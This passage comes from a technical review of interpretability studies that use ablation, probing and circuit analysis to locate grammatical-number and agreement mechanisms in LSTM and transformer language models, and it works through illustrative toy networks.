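At "boy", the forget gate clears the old value and the input gate lets in a new one. After that, the closed input gate keeps out everything else, including the plural "cars". If the input gate had been half open at "cars", the cell value would have moved to −0.5.

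Just before the verb, the output gate opens. The unit's hidden-state value becomes tanh(−0.9), or about −0.72, and the output layer multiplies it by a separate weight for each word in the vocabulary. Suppose the weight is −2 for "greets" and +2 for "greet". The unit then raises the score of "greets" by 1.4 and lowers that of "greet" by the same amount, which multiplies the odds of "greets" over "greet" by more than 17.

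The two real units follow this scheme closely. Unit 988 stores a negative value after a singular subject, and unit 776 does so after a plural one. Their output weights to singular and plural verb forms fall into separate clusters, with the signs that this encoding requires. The output weights of two arbitrary comparison units showed no such separation.

The one departure from the ideal is that the input gate does not close completely at the word right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns such as "boy scouts", where the second noun determines the number. The partly open gate may also explain why unit 988's cell value is below −1 just before the verb. The input gate and the candidate both have magnitudes below 1, so a single word can't push the cell value that far.

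### What the rest of the network encodes

The network still handled short sentences without either unit, so it must also encode number elsewhere. To find out how, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the subject's number from the network's activity at the subject, leaving out units 776 and 988. They then tested this classifier at every later word, using only the incongruent conditions, such as "the boy near the cars" and "the boys near the car".

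They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random example with a plural subject gets a higher "plural" score than a random example with a singular subject. The AUC stayed fairly high until the second "the" and fell to zero around the second noun. Classifiers that used only unit 776 or only unit 988 did well throughout.

An AUC of 0.5 would mean the scores contain no information about the subject's number. An AUC of zero means every singular subject scored higher than every plural one. The classifier could be this consistently wrong only if the activations contained information about number, and reversing its predictions would make it perfect.

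*Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds*, a study of brain activity, interprets scores below 0.5 in the same way. It trained a classifier on activity at 114 ms to tell unexpected sounds from standard ones. The classifier had an AUC of 70.7% at that time, but only 34.3% at 200 ms. The study concludes that the pattern of activity had partly inverted by then.

In the LSTM, an inverted pattern has two possible explanations. The units may now encode the number of "cars" instead of "boy", or they may still encode the number of "boy" but with the sign reversed. Incongruent sentences can't be used to tell these apart, because the attractor's number is always the opposite of the subject's. The first explanation is much more plausible, because units with a reversed sign would favour the wrong verb even after "the boys near the cars", where the intact model is right 99%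 of the time.

Retraining the classifier at the second noun would not have helped if it again saw only incongruent sentences. Suppose a unit's value at that point is +1 if the latest noun is plural and −1 if it is singular:

| Condition | Subject | Unit's value | Classifier trained at the subject | Classifier retrained on SP and PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP | singular | +1 | plural (wrong) | singular (right) |
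| PS | plural | −1 | singular (wrong) | plural (right) |
| SS | singular | −1 | singular (right) | plural (wrong) |
| PP | plural | +1 | plural (right) | singular (wrong) |

The retrained classifier learns to reverse the sign and gets every incongruent sentence right. A researcher could easily conclude that the unit still encodes the subject's number, when it encodes only the attractor's. Training and testing on all four conditions would expose the mistake, because a classifier trained on this unit would then predict the subject's number with 50% accuracy.

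Lakretz and colleagues found ten units in the second layer that behave like the one in the table, and they call these ten short-range number units. The units' output weights to singular and plural verbs are also separated. Each unit alone gives an AUC above 0.9 while the network processes the subject, but the AUC falls to zero once an interfering noun appears.

Ablating units one at a time had not revealed these ten. When Lakretz and colleagues ablated them together, accuracy on the easy sentences fell significantly more than in the random controls (p < 0.01 on every easy template). The same was true when they also ablated units 776 and 988. The short-range units therefore contribute to agreement, but no single one is necessary. The paper reports only significance levels for these tests, not how much accuracy the network lost.

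### Units that track sentence structure

The input gates of the two number units have to open at the subject and stay closed at the attractor, although both words are nouns, so something in the network must distinguish the two positions. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track syntactic structure, this time starting with a probe.

The probe predicted syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at each word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", depth rises from 1 at "Ten" to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are". Words later in a sentence tend to be deeper, so the researchers chose 4,033 words for which position and depth were not correlated. A linear regression on the hidden-state activations of all units accounted for 85% of the variation in depth on held-out data (R² = 0.85). The researchers then selected the units whose weights were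 more than three standard deviations from the mean as candidate syntax units.

A unit can get a large weight without tracking depth. Suppose unit A equals depth plus some noise, and unit B equals that noise alone. The best prediction of depth is A minus B, so B gets as large a weight as A despite containing nothing about depth. Lakretz and colleagues note that correlations between units make the weights hard to interpret, so they also ablated the selected units as a group.

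Accuracy fell more than in random groups of the same size on all five tests with interfering nouns that they report:

| Test | p |
|---|---|
| Linzen and colleagues' corpus sentences | 0.024 |
| the boy near the cars | < 0.001 |
| the boys near the car | 0.052 |
| the boy near the cars kindly | 0.011 |
| the boys near the car kindly | 0.034 |

This is moderate evidence that the group matters for agreement. Only one of the five results would pass a correction for the number of tests, but all five are in the same direction, which strengthens the evidence. The experiment also doesn't show which units in the group are responsible.

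Only one candidate unit, 1150, had an activation pattern that was easy to interpret. Its cell value rises between the subject and the main verb and drops abruptly after the main verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb separates the two.

### Evidence from connection weights

The learned weights provide a third kind of evidence, which requires no probe or ablation. In the gate equations, W contains one weight from each unit in the layer to each gate. Lakretz and colleagues scaled each weight by the sending unit's maximum activity, then compared the weights from unit 1150 to the gates of the two number units with all the other weights to those gates. The table shows how many standard deviations unit 1150's weights are from the mean.

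| From unit 1150 to | Forget gate | Input gate |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 776 | +8.1 | −16.2 |
| Unit 988 | +11.2 | −7.2 |

Unit 1150 is positive between subject and verb, so it pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which preserves the stored number. For example, if it contributed +4 to a forget gate and −4 to an input gate and the other inputs to each gate summed to zero, the gates would be at 0.98 and 0.02. When unit 1150 turns negative at the end of the dependency, it pushes both gates the other way, so the number units can store a new value.

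The two number units also inhibit each other. The weights between them are positive, but each unit's value is negative when it stores a number, so each pushes the other's gates towards 0. This helps prevent the network from storing "singular" and "plural" at once.

The weights fit the activation patterns well, but they don't show how much the network depends on unit 1150. If this unit alone controlled the number units, zeroing it should have been about as harmful as zeroing unit 776 or 988, but no other unit had a comparable effect in the single-unit scan. Other syntax units probably help set the gates, and the words themselves may too, through U.

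Chien and colleagues independently found that unit 1150 has more strong connections to the second layer's gates than any other unit, so its role is probably broader than grammatical number.

To measure how long each unit retains earlier context, they also gave the LSTM the second part of a long sentence after either its real first part or a random one, and tracked how quickly the difference in each unit's activation faded. The difference halved after about seven words for unit 1150 but after only about three for the two number units, which ranked 129th of 635. The number units can carry information over long distances, but here they probably stored a new subject's number, because the two parts of each sentence were joined by ", and", which often introduces a new clause with its own subject.

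### Two units against a whole layer

Giulianelli and colleagues' probes recovered number from all ten components of this LSTM, while ablating units one at a time identified only two units. Both methods point to the second layer, and most of the remaining difference arises because they measure different things.

A probe of the second layer's cell state can combine all 650 units, so we can't tell from its high accuracy whether two units or hundreds carry the information. But ablating one unit at a time finds only units that the rest of the network cannot replace.

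Ablating units one at a time can miss information that a layer carries. No unit in the LSTM's first layer stood out, although probes could decode number from the layer's hidden and cell states. Information about a word can reach the second layer only through the first, so the first layer must carry the subject's number at least briefly, evidently without relying heavily on any one unit.

The two methods can identify the same units when researchers also decode from single units. At the subject, the ten short-range units give an AUC above 0.9, so choosing units by how well they encode number at that word would not single out 776 and 988. Unlike the short-range units, these two can still be decoded with the same readout after an attractor, and a classifier tested across time can detect this without ablation.

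The "surface" and "deep" codes that Giulianelli and colleagues inferred may correspond to these two kinds of unit. The short-range units would provide the surface code, which is short-lived and appears around the subject, while units 776 and 988 would provide the deep code, which lasts until the verb. Repeating the probes on the later words without those two units would test this.

Giulianelli and colleagues trained their probes for single time steps only on sentences that contained an attractor. A probe trained at step 4, after the attractor, could therefore have succeeded by reversing the attractor's number, like the retrained classifier in the table. Their transfer test makes this unlikely for the sentences that the LSTM got right. The probe from step 4 worked well at steps 1 and 2, where the subject is still the latest noun and reversing that noun's number would have given systematically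 wrong answers.

The two studies seem to disagree about why the LSTM makes mistakes. Giulianelli and colleagues found that when the network chose the wrong verb, number was already harder to read at the subject. Lakretz and colleagues found that units 776 and 988 almost always favour the right verb, even when the network as a whole chooses the wrong one. They suggest that interference from the short-range units causes these errors.

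Their observation is qualitative, and their subjects come from only 20 nouns. Wikipedia sentences are more varied, and the network may sometimes fail to identify the subject in the first place. Each explanation could then be right for some sentences. Recording units 776 and 988 on the Wikipedia sentences that the LSTM gets wrong would help settle the question.

It is also unclear whether other units keep any trace of the subject's number after an attractor. The decoding experiment shows that they encode the number of the latest noun, but its classifier was trained at the subject. Giulianelli and colleagues found that classifiers trained there transfer poorly to other positions, so this one could have missed a trace of the subject's number in a different form.

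### Twenty models and a second language

Results from one English network might be an accident of its training. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) repeated the ablations on 20 Italian LSTMs. One came from Gulordava and colleagues, and the other 19 differed from it only in their random starting weights. Italian has the advantage that its plural verbs, unlike English ones, differ in form from the infinitive.

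In every model, at least one unit had an exceptional effect, but no single ablation reduced accuracy to chance. In the original Italian network, zeroing unit 815 lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% on sentences with a plural subject and a singular attractor (PS). In the reverse condition (SP), accuracy fell only from 98% to 95%, but this drop was 30 standard deviations from the average effect of a single unit. That distance is so large because most units have almost no effect, so it is a poor measure of how much the network depends on unit 815.

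The researchers then ranked all units by their individual effects and ablated the top one, the top two, and so on up to ten. On PS sentences, average accuracy fell to chance with two units ablated, and three were enough for every model. Ablating more units lowered the average to about 10%. This procedure avoids testing every combination, but it can miss units that substitute for each other, because ablating only one of them has little effect.

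The paper explains the 10% as a default to the singular, the opposite of the default expected in English. The attractor in PS sentences is also singular, so a network that made the verb agree with the most recent noun would make the same errors. But such a network would also fail on SP sentences, and the models did consistently better on those than on PS sentences, which supports the paper's explanation.

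In 19 of the 20 models, the most important unit stored number much as the English units did, with an input gate that opened at the subject and a forget gate that stayed high until the verb. Seven of these units encoded both singular and plural, with positive values for one and negative values for the other. The rest responded to only one, as the English units did.

Italian adjectives also agree with their subject in gender, as in "il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso" ("the boy next to the woman is short"). On sentences where the two nouns differ in gender, ablating one unit sharply reduced average accuracy. After three units were ablated, accuracy was 56% for masculine subjects and 52% for feminine ones. Ablation had found a few important units for gender too, but this time the model did not default to masculine or feminine without them.

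### A prediction for intact networks

If so few units carry number over long distances, the network should do poorly when it must track two subjects at once. Lakretz, Dehaene and King (2020) derive a general limit on sentence processing from this idea in *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* In "the boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the long-range units must hold the number of "boy" until "knows". That leaves only the short-range units for "farmer", and the attractor "fathers" overwrites their values before "watches".

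Lakretz and colleagues tested this on the intact Italian networks. When the two subjects differed in number, the original network did worse than chance on the inner verb, mostly giving it the outer subject's number. Without the inner attractor, as in "the boy that the farmer watches knows the daughters", it did better than chance. It also made almost no errors when the first dependency ended before the second began, as in "the son says that the friend next to the boy knows".

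This is valuable support for the ablation results because it comes from intact networks. Doubly nested sentences are rare in the training text, which may also contribute to the errors. In a parallel experiment, 61 Italian speakers also made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, but they stayed slightly above chance where the network fell below it.

Results differ somewhat when the network is trained on more nested sentences. In *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* (2021), Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues trained LSTMs on an artificial language in which nested dependencies are common. They ablated single units in one of these networks and looked for critical ones, whose ablation brought accuracy on a verb below 55%. No unit was critical for the innermost verb, which is closest to its subject. For verbs further out, unit 23 was often critical when the subject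 was singular. For plural subjects, single units were critical only in sentences with five nested dependencies.

Unit 23 encoded the grammatical number of several nouns at once. Just before each verb, its value differed depending on whether the noun that the verb had to agree with was singular or plural. Counting the units that matter under ablation therefore doesn't by itself show how many subjects a network can keep track of.

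## Redundancy and general damage in ablation results

None of the LSTM's ten short-range units stood out when ablated alone, but ablating all ten together hurt agreement. A unit's ablation score can therefore understate its role, because other units may do the same job. The score can also overstate the unit's role if overwriting the unit disrupts the whole network, because agreement then suffers even if the unit has no special link to number.

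### A network with three number units

Suppose three units each carry the subject's number y, which is +1 for a plural and −1 for a singular. The network adds the three values and chooses the plural verb if the total is positive and the singular verb if it is negative. An attractor adds −1.5y to the total.

| Number units set to zero | Total without attractor | Total with attractor |
|---|---|---|
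| none | 3y | 1.5y |
| one | 2y | 0.5y |
| two | y | −0.5y |
| three | 0 | −1.5y |

The network picks the right verb when the total has the same sign as y. Zeroing any one unit therefore causes no errors, with or without an attractor. Zeroing two makes the network wrong on every sentence with an attractor and on none without. A scan of single units would show no drop in accuracy for any of the three, although a probe can read number perfectly from each of them.

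A fourth unit could also equal y but have no connection to the output. A probe can decode y from it perfectly, and zeroing it changes nothing, so neither test distinguishes it from the three units that the network uses. Ablating pairs does, because when an attractor is present, zeroing units 1 and 2 causes errors, while zeroing unit 1 and the idle unit does not.

A graded measure such as the agreement gap would also distinguish a number unit from the idle unit, because the total falls from 3 to 2 only when a number unit is zeroed.

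To illustrate general damage, suppose the network also has a unit that always outputs 2, which the next layer cancels by subtracting 2. Zeroing this unit lowers every total by 2. After a plural subject with an attractor, the total falls from 1.5 to −0.5 and the network chooses the wrong verb. In the other three conditions it still chooses the right one. The unit therefore looks like a plural unit that matters only when there is an attractor, much as unit 776 did in the LSTM, but a probe could not recover the subject's number from its constant output. Replacing the unit's output with its mean, which is 2, would do no harm. The evidence that unit 776 is a plural unit is much stronger, because Lakretz and colleagues also showed that its activation depends on the subject's number and that its output weights separate singular from plural verbs.

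A random control would not expose the constant unit, because zeroing an arbitrary unit does less harm than zeroing this one. Random controls show how much damage to expect from ablating arbitrary units. To find out whether an ablation's damage is specific to number, researchers also have to check what else it changes.

### Six neurons that vote

Testing every group of units is infeasible, so researchers need a way to choose candidates. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that tend to matter for the same prompts. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated every neuron's influence on the predicted next word as

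a = |h · ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h|

where h is the neuron's activation and ŷ is the word the model considers most likely. They kept the five most influential neurons per layer, linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and divided the resulting graph into groups, which they call communities.

They then tested the groups by ablation on new prompts. Their measure was the KL divergence between the intact model's next-word probabilities p and those after ablation, q:

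KL = Σ p(w) log(p(w) / q(w))

It is zero if the ablation changes nothing.

One group has six neurons, one in each of six layers, and promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model predicts "essential" with a probability of 0.75. Without the six neurons its top prediction is "crucial". The researchers tested the group on 8,000 prompts ending in "an":

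| Neurons removed from the six layers | Median KL | Mean change in probability of the top word |
|---|---|---|
| the six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| all but four "always on" neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| all but the six and the four "always on" neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The researchers treat the "always on" neurons separately because they affect so many prompts. The six layers have 86,016 MLP neurons in total, but ten of them account for nearly all of these layers' effect on most of the prompts. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Removing only the six "always on" neurons did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons, which suggests that some of the others make the prediction worse once those six are gone.

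Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the group had passed their tests. They kept the other neurons in these MLP layers switched off, apart from the "always on" ones, so that nothing else there could compensate for any of the six that were off.

| Group members removed | Mean KL |
|---|---|
| none | 0.06 |
| any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
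| layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| all six | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron is the strongest, reducing the KL from 4.56 to 0.68 on its own. Yet removing it from the full group of six makes almost no difference, and the neurons in layers 5 and 12 together can keep the KL at about 0.2. Removing neurons one at a time would therefore have missed all six. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting".

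KL is a graded measure, but it barely changes when one neuron is removed, possibly because a probability close to 1 changes little even when the odds fall sharply. Suppose the odds of a vowel-initial word are 1,000 to 1 and each neuron contributes a factor of 10. Removing one neuron leaves odds of 100 to 1, and if nothing else changes, the KL is only 0.007. It rises to 0.09 with two neurons removed, 0.69 with three and 2.4 with four. The first removals look harmless even though the neurons contribute equally and none takes over from another. On a log-odds scale, which the agreement gap uses, each removal would produce the same drop of 2.3.

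Not every group is redundant. In a group of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so ablating neurons one at a time would easily identify it.

One of the other groups handles number agreement. Its nine neurons, each in a different layer, control whether "is" or "are" follows "there". After "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there", the intact model gives "are" a probability close to 1, but without the nine neurons it gives "is" a probability of 0.65.

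It is unclear how typical such small groups are. A group of up to 128 neurons could explain at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with about 3% for shuffled groups. The method may miss many groups, and it covers only the last word of each prompt. In "the boys near the car", it would miss neurons that process the plural at "boys".

### A circuit for agreement in Pythia

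Yao and colleagues looked at both the subject and the last word before the verb. They also used gradients to find candidates and interventions to test them, but measured the results by the agreement gap G. Let b be a sentence and s the same sentence with the subject's number switched. For a group of components C, they define

necessity = (G_b − G_(C←avg)) / G_b

sufficiency = (G_b − G_(C←s)) / (G_b − G_s)

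where G_(C←avg) is the gap on b when C has its average activations, and G_(C←s) is the gap on b when C has its activations from s. Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears without C's information. Sufficiency compares switching number in C alone with switching it in the sentence. This differs from the test of sufficiency that Shilov and colleagues used, which removes the other neurons and checks whether the prediction survives.

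After a plural subject with no attractor, the units of the invented network total 3. If singulars and plurals are equally common, each unit's average is 0, so replacing one unit's value with its average lowers the total to 2. Switching that unit to −1 lowers the total to 1, whereas making the subject singular would lower it to −3. The unit's necessity and sufficiency are both 1/3, which fairly describes a contribution that measuring accuracy would miss.

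In the fully trained pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues assembled a circuit of 18 MLP neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject. They respond strongly to plural nouns, but they respond to singular nouns hardly more than to words that aren't nouns. Head 7 in layer 13 carries the information to the last word before the verb, where the other eight neurons influence the choice of verb form.

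They compared this circuit with a much larger set containing the same head and every MLP neuron in layers 1 to 12 at the subject and layers 14 and 15 at the last word. The gap in the intact model was 3.48.

| Components | Gap with average activations | Necessity | Gap with switched activations | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 neurons and the head | 0.76 | 78% | −2.29 | 83% |
| About 115,000 neurons and the head | 0.58 | 83% | −2.64 | 88% |

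The larger set has about 6,000 times as many neurons but is only five points more necessary. This is good evidence against a large reserve of number information in the same layers, because averaging such a reserve along with the circuit would have done much more damage. Replacing the other neurons while leaving the circuit intact would be weaker evidence, because the circuit could compensate for the loss. Yao and colleagues did this too, using activations from sentences with the opposite number, and the gap stayed at 3.54.

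This set doesn't capture all the redundancy, and the researchers don't regard their circuit as the complete mechanism. A second head in layer 15 and neurons at the preposition also carry some of the signal. Even when the activations of the whole larger set were replaced with their averages, the model still favoured the right verb by odds of about 1.8 to 1.

Number is very concentrated within the head. The researchers trained a single direction in the head's 256-dimensional output so that switching activations along it would switch the verb. Averaging that direction removed 71% of the agreement gap, slightly more than the 67% removed by averaging the whole head. Averaging everything else in the head's output slightly increased the gap.

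The circuit also worked on sentences with relative clauses and on examples from Wikipedia, where necessity was between 73% and 86%. But adding an adverb before the verb, as in "the guard near the doctors often", lowered sufficiency from 83% to 42%. The researchers suggest that the last eight neurons may be specific to predictions right after a noun. In the LSTM, by contrast, units 776 and 988 mattered whether or not "kindly" came before the verb.

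### A location that moves during training

Pythia's developers published versions of their models from many points in training, so Yao and colleagues could follow the circuit over time. They counted how many top-ranked neurons at the subject were needed to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. They also ranked the attention heads by the lower of the two scores.

| Training step of pythia-1b | Neurons needed at the subject | Leading head | Its score |
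|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | layer 15, head 7 | 49% |
| 8,000 | 42 | layer 15, head 7 | 43% |
| 18,000 | 21 | layer 13, head 7 | 41% |
| 143,000 | 31 | layer 13, head 7 | 67% |

The model's behaviour changed much less. Accuracy was 99.0% at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end, and the agreement gap rose slightly from 3.21 to 3.48. A researcher who scanned single neurons at step 2,000 would probably have found nothing remarkable and might have concluded that language models distribute grammatical number over hundreds of neurons, but the same scan at the end of training would have given quite different results.

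The leading head also changed in six of ten training runs of the smaller pythia-410m. In one run that had a sudden setback in training, the model kept its agreement ability, but none of the 12 neurons it needed at step 50,000 was among the 30 it needed at the end. An ablation result therefore applies only to one set of weights. A neuron's being critical for agreement in one model is weak evidence of where another model stores grammatical number, even if both models are equally good at agreement.

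### Compensation by later layers

In the three-unit network, the ablation doesn't change what the other two units do. But McGrath and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Hydra Effect* that later layers in a language model can compensate for an ablated one.

Suppose a later unit in the invented network reduces any total above 2 to 2. After a plural subject without an attractor, it reduces the intact network's total of 3 to 2. If we zero one number unit, the total is already 2 and the later unit stays inactive. The output is the same in both cases, so even a graded measure of it would show no effect. Recording activations during the ablation would distinguish this from plain redundancy, because the later unit goes from active to inactive while the remaining number units don't change.

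Pythia-1b has neurons that might play this part. Five of the eight neurons at the last word reduce the agreement gap, and averaging all five raised it by 24.7%. Four are active mainly after plural subjects and one mainly after singular subjects. If an ablation removed the number signal before it reached these neurons, they should reduce the gap less, which would offset some of the ablation's effect. Yao and colleagues did not test this, but such an offset would mean that the score of a component earlier in the circuit understates its direct contribution.

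These neurons also affect the circuit's own score. Its necessity of 78% is a net figure, because the ablation removes five neurons that oppose agreement along with the 13 neurons and one head that support it. The researchers kept strong opponents in the circuit because they wanted to represent the mechanism rather than maximize the score.

### Selected units against random ones

Yao and colleagues left the first MLP layer (layer 0) out of their comparison because averaging its output at the subject was "globally destructive". It raised the average negative log-probability of the correct verb by 0.82, which means the probability fell by more than half. Doing the same to layer 5 changed almost nothing. The researchers suggest that layer 0 may construct the number feature. However, they report only the correct verb's probability for this test, so readers cannot tell whether the damage was general,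 which would have lowered the wrong verb's probability just as much, or the model lost number information, which would have raised it.

Random controls address the same problem for groups of units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, by Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), used them on seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets, they recorded the residual stream at the last word of 500 grammatical and 500 ungrammatical sentences. They selected the units whose activations differed most reliably in size between the two kinds of sentence, set these units to zero, and measured the drop in accuracy on the set's other 500 pairs. The table shows the average drop in percentage points over all sets and models.

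| Share of units set to zero | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |

Ablating the top 5% of units does the most damage, but ablating random units produces 84% of that drop. The smaller groups are much more informative, although their effects are modest. Without the random control, the top 5% would look like the best evidence.

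It isn't surprising that zeroing random units of the residual stream does so much harm, since many directions depend on each unit and even 1% of the units is a large number (870 in Gemma-3-4B).

The effect also varies widely between models, which the averages don't show. When the top 1% was ablated, Gemma lost 20.91 points and Mistral lost 12.72, but the other five models lost only 3.9 on average, and DeepSeek lost 0.76. DeepSeek's small drop could mean that it has more redundancy or that the selection picked the wrong units, and we can't tell which from these results.

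When the researchers selected units separately on two halves of a set, 63% to 95% of the units were the same, compared with 1% expected by chance. But sets with more consistent units did not show significantly larger ablation effects (r = 0.16, p = 0.18). So how reliably units respond to an error is a poor guide to how much the model depends on them.

One reason may be that the researchers selected units by their response at the last word of a sentence. By then, the model has already assigned a probability to every word that counts towards the score. Ablating the units can therefore lower accuracy only through what they do at earlier words, which the researchers did not measure when selecting them.

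The paper's title refers to the overlap between the sets of selected units. Two test sets for subject-verb agreement shared 40% of their selected units on average. Test sets for different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb and determiner-noun ("these dogs"), shared 15% to 23%, while those for agreement and other phenomena shared 6% to 8%. In Gemma, the units selected for subject-verb agreement also overlapped more between languages with similar syntax. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their evidence is mainly correlational. A direct test would be to ablate the units selected for determiner-noun agreement and see whether subject-verb agreement suffers more than, say, quantifiers. This would also be a stricter control than ablating random units, because all the units compared would respond to errors of some kind.

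### Features for grammatical violations

Hardy and Padó (2026) included a test of selectivity in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* They used sparse autoencoders to look for features that detect ungrammaticality and lower the probability the model assigns to a sentence. In six models with up to 9 billion parameters, they chose the features that were more active on BLiMP's ungrammatical sentences than on its grammatical ones. They set these features to zero, one layer at a time, and compared the results with those from zeroing the same number of random features.

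A real violation detector should pass three tests:

1. Ablating it makes ungrammatical sentences more probable, and does so more than ablating random features.
2. Grammatical sentences hardly change, with an average shift in log-probability below 0.05 that is no different from the random control.
3. The ablation affects ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones.

The six models and 13 categories of sentences give 78 combinations. Of these, 61 passed the first test in at least one layer, 19 passed the second and 30 the third. Only four passed all three in the same layer, and one of those, in GPT-2, was the only one that was statistically significant throughout. Hardy and Padó conclude that the models contain information about violations but that it cannot be cleanly separated from general information about the sentence.

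The third test does not quite match its description. Its formula subtracts the log-probability of the grammatical sentence from that of the ungrammatical one after ablation, but does not subtract the difference before ablation. It therefore checks whether the ablated model prefers ungrammatical sentences. For island effects, which concern where a question word can come from, GPT-2 passes even though ablation lowered the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences slightly more than that of grammatical ones (by 0.80 and 0.73). The intact model evidently already preferred the ungrammatical sentences on average.

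The paper also reports the change for each kind of sentence in GPT-2, so the comparison is easy to make directly:

| Category | Change for ungrammatical sentences | Change for grammatical sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | +0.26 | +0.23 | +0.03 |
| Determiner-noun agreement | +0.19 | +0.05 | +0.14 |
| Quantifiers | +0.44 | +0.13 | +0.31 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | +0.59 | +0.20 | +0.39 |

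The difference is positive in all 13 categories except island effects. With random features it never exceeds about 0.01. This is more encouraging than the counts, though the figures come from the most favourable layer for each category and some of the differences are tiny. The second test is still a failure, because the ablation usually changes grammatical sentences too. For subject-verb agreement, nearly all of the effect is general.

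Hardy and Padó suggest that their score may pick the wrong features, the autoencoders may merge the right ones into others, or the relevant features may be spread over several layers. In the last case, ablating one layer at a time would run into the redundancy problem again.

These results may be compatible with the success of grammaticality probes, although the two seem to conflict. Li and Kim found a signal in all 25 of their models, and Wang and colleagues' probe separated BLiMP's pairs better than sentence probabilities did. However, the studies used different sets of models, and a probe can combine every unit in a layer, whereas the ablation study could only remove features its autoencoders had learned. A model could easily encode grammaticality in a direction that a probe finds, without having a few features whose removal affects only ungrammatical sentences.

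Timing also matters, because the signal that Li and Kim found appears only after the model has read the error. In "these dogs likes to jump", a feature that becomes active at "likes" can affect the probability of "to jump" but not that of "likes", which the model assigned one word earlier. Ablating a violation detector would therefore not change the model's choice between "like" and "likes", even if the model has such a detector and uses it. That choice depends on the number of "dogs", which the model has to retain until it predicts the verb.

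## Which replacement value counts as neutral

To ablate a unit, the experimenter has to replace its activation with another number, because the network cannot run without a value there. Ideally, that number carries no information about the sentence. Zero means "no information" only if the rest of the network treats it that way. A unit at zero adds nothing to the weighted sums in the next layer, but those sums also contain constants (such as the b in an LSTM's gate equations), which the network learned while the unit had its usual values. This is why zeroing the invented unit that always outputs 2 caused errors.

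Setting a unit to zero may not hide the subject's grammatical number. If the unit is at 0 after every plural subject and at some other value after every singular one, the next layer receives the same value from that unit as it would after a plural subject.

### Five replacement values

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) sets out the common replacement values. In the table, a(x) is the activation that sentence x produces, M(x) is the intact model's output, and M(x, c) is its output when the experimenter sets the activation to c. X is a random sentence from some reference data, E is the average over those data, and the loss L measures how far the ablated output is from the intact one.

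| Replacement | Value written for sentence x | Removes | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | everything about x, and the unit's usual level | nothing |
| Mean | E[a(X)] | whatever varies across the reference data | whatever is constant across them |
| Resample | a(x′) for a random reference sentence x′ | everything specific to x | a value that the unit really produces |
| Counterfactual | a(π(x)), where π(x) is x with the feature changed | the feature | everything else that x and π(x) share |
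| Optimal | the constant c that minimises E[L(M(X, c), M(X))] | everything specific to x | the level that disturbs the output least |

The information that mean ablation removes depends on the reference data. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, regard this as an advantage because it lets researchers isolate a narrow task. If a verb comes next in every reference sentence, the mean preserves that information, and any damage affects which verb the model chooses. But the mean can also preserve the feature under study. If every reference sentence had a plural subject, the mean would encode a plural subject too, and ablation would not remove that information.

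Counterfactual ablation needs a suitable partner for every sentence. Li and Janson describe this partner as a neutral input that lacks the information the task requires. Few English subjects are neutral in number ("the sheep" is one), so experiments on agreement tend to switch the number instead, from "the boys near the car" to "the boy near the car". This measures the effect of giving the unit the wrong number, which is a harsher test than giving it no information about number.

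Li and Janson call this a partial ablation because the replacement value still depends on the sentence x, so it can carry information about x, for example that the subject is a person. They call the other four total ablations because their replacement values don't depend on x.

### One unit under five replacements

Suppose a unit's activation a is −1 after a singular subject and 0 after a plural one, and half of the sentences are singular. Let the log-odds of the singular verb be

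d = −3a − 1

Then d is 2 after a singular subject and −1 after a plural one, so the intact model always chooses the right verb. The table shows the effect of each replacement. The log loss is −log p(correct verb), averaged over all sentences.

| Replacement | Value of a | d | Singular sentences right | Plural sentences right | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1 or 0 | 2 or −1 | 100% | 100% | 0.22 |
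| zero | 0 | −1 | 0% | 100% | 0.81 |
| mean | −0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0.72 |
| resample | −1 or 0 at random | 2 or −1 | 50% | 50% | 0.97 |
| counterfactual (number switched) | 0 or −1 | −1 or 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.72 |
| optimal | −1/3 | 0 | tie | tie | 0.69 |

A researcher who used zero would call this a singular unit, because ablating it causes errors on the singular sentences but not the plural ones, while one who used the mean would call it a plural unit. Both replacements remove the same information. The results differ because the model's prediction switches between singular and plural at a = −1/3, which lies between zero and the mean.

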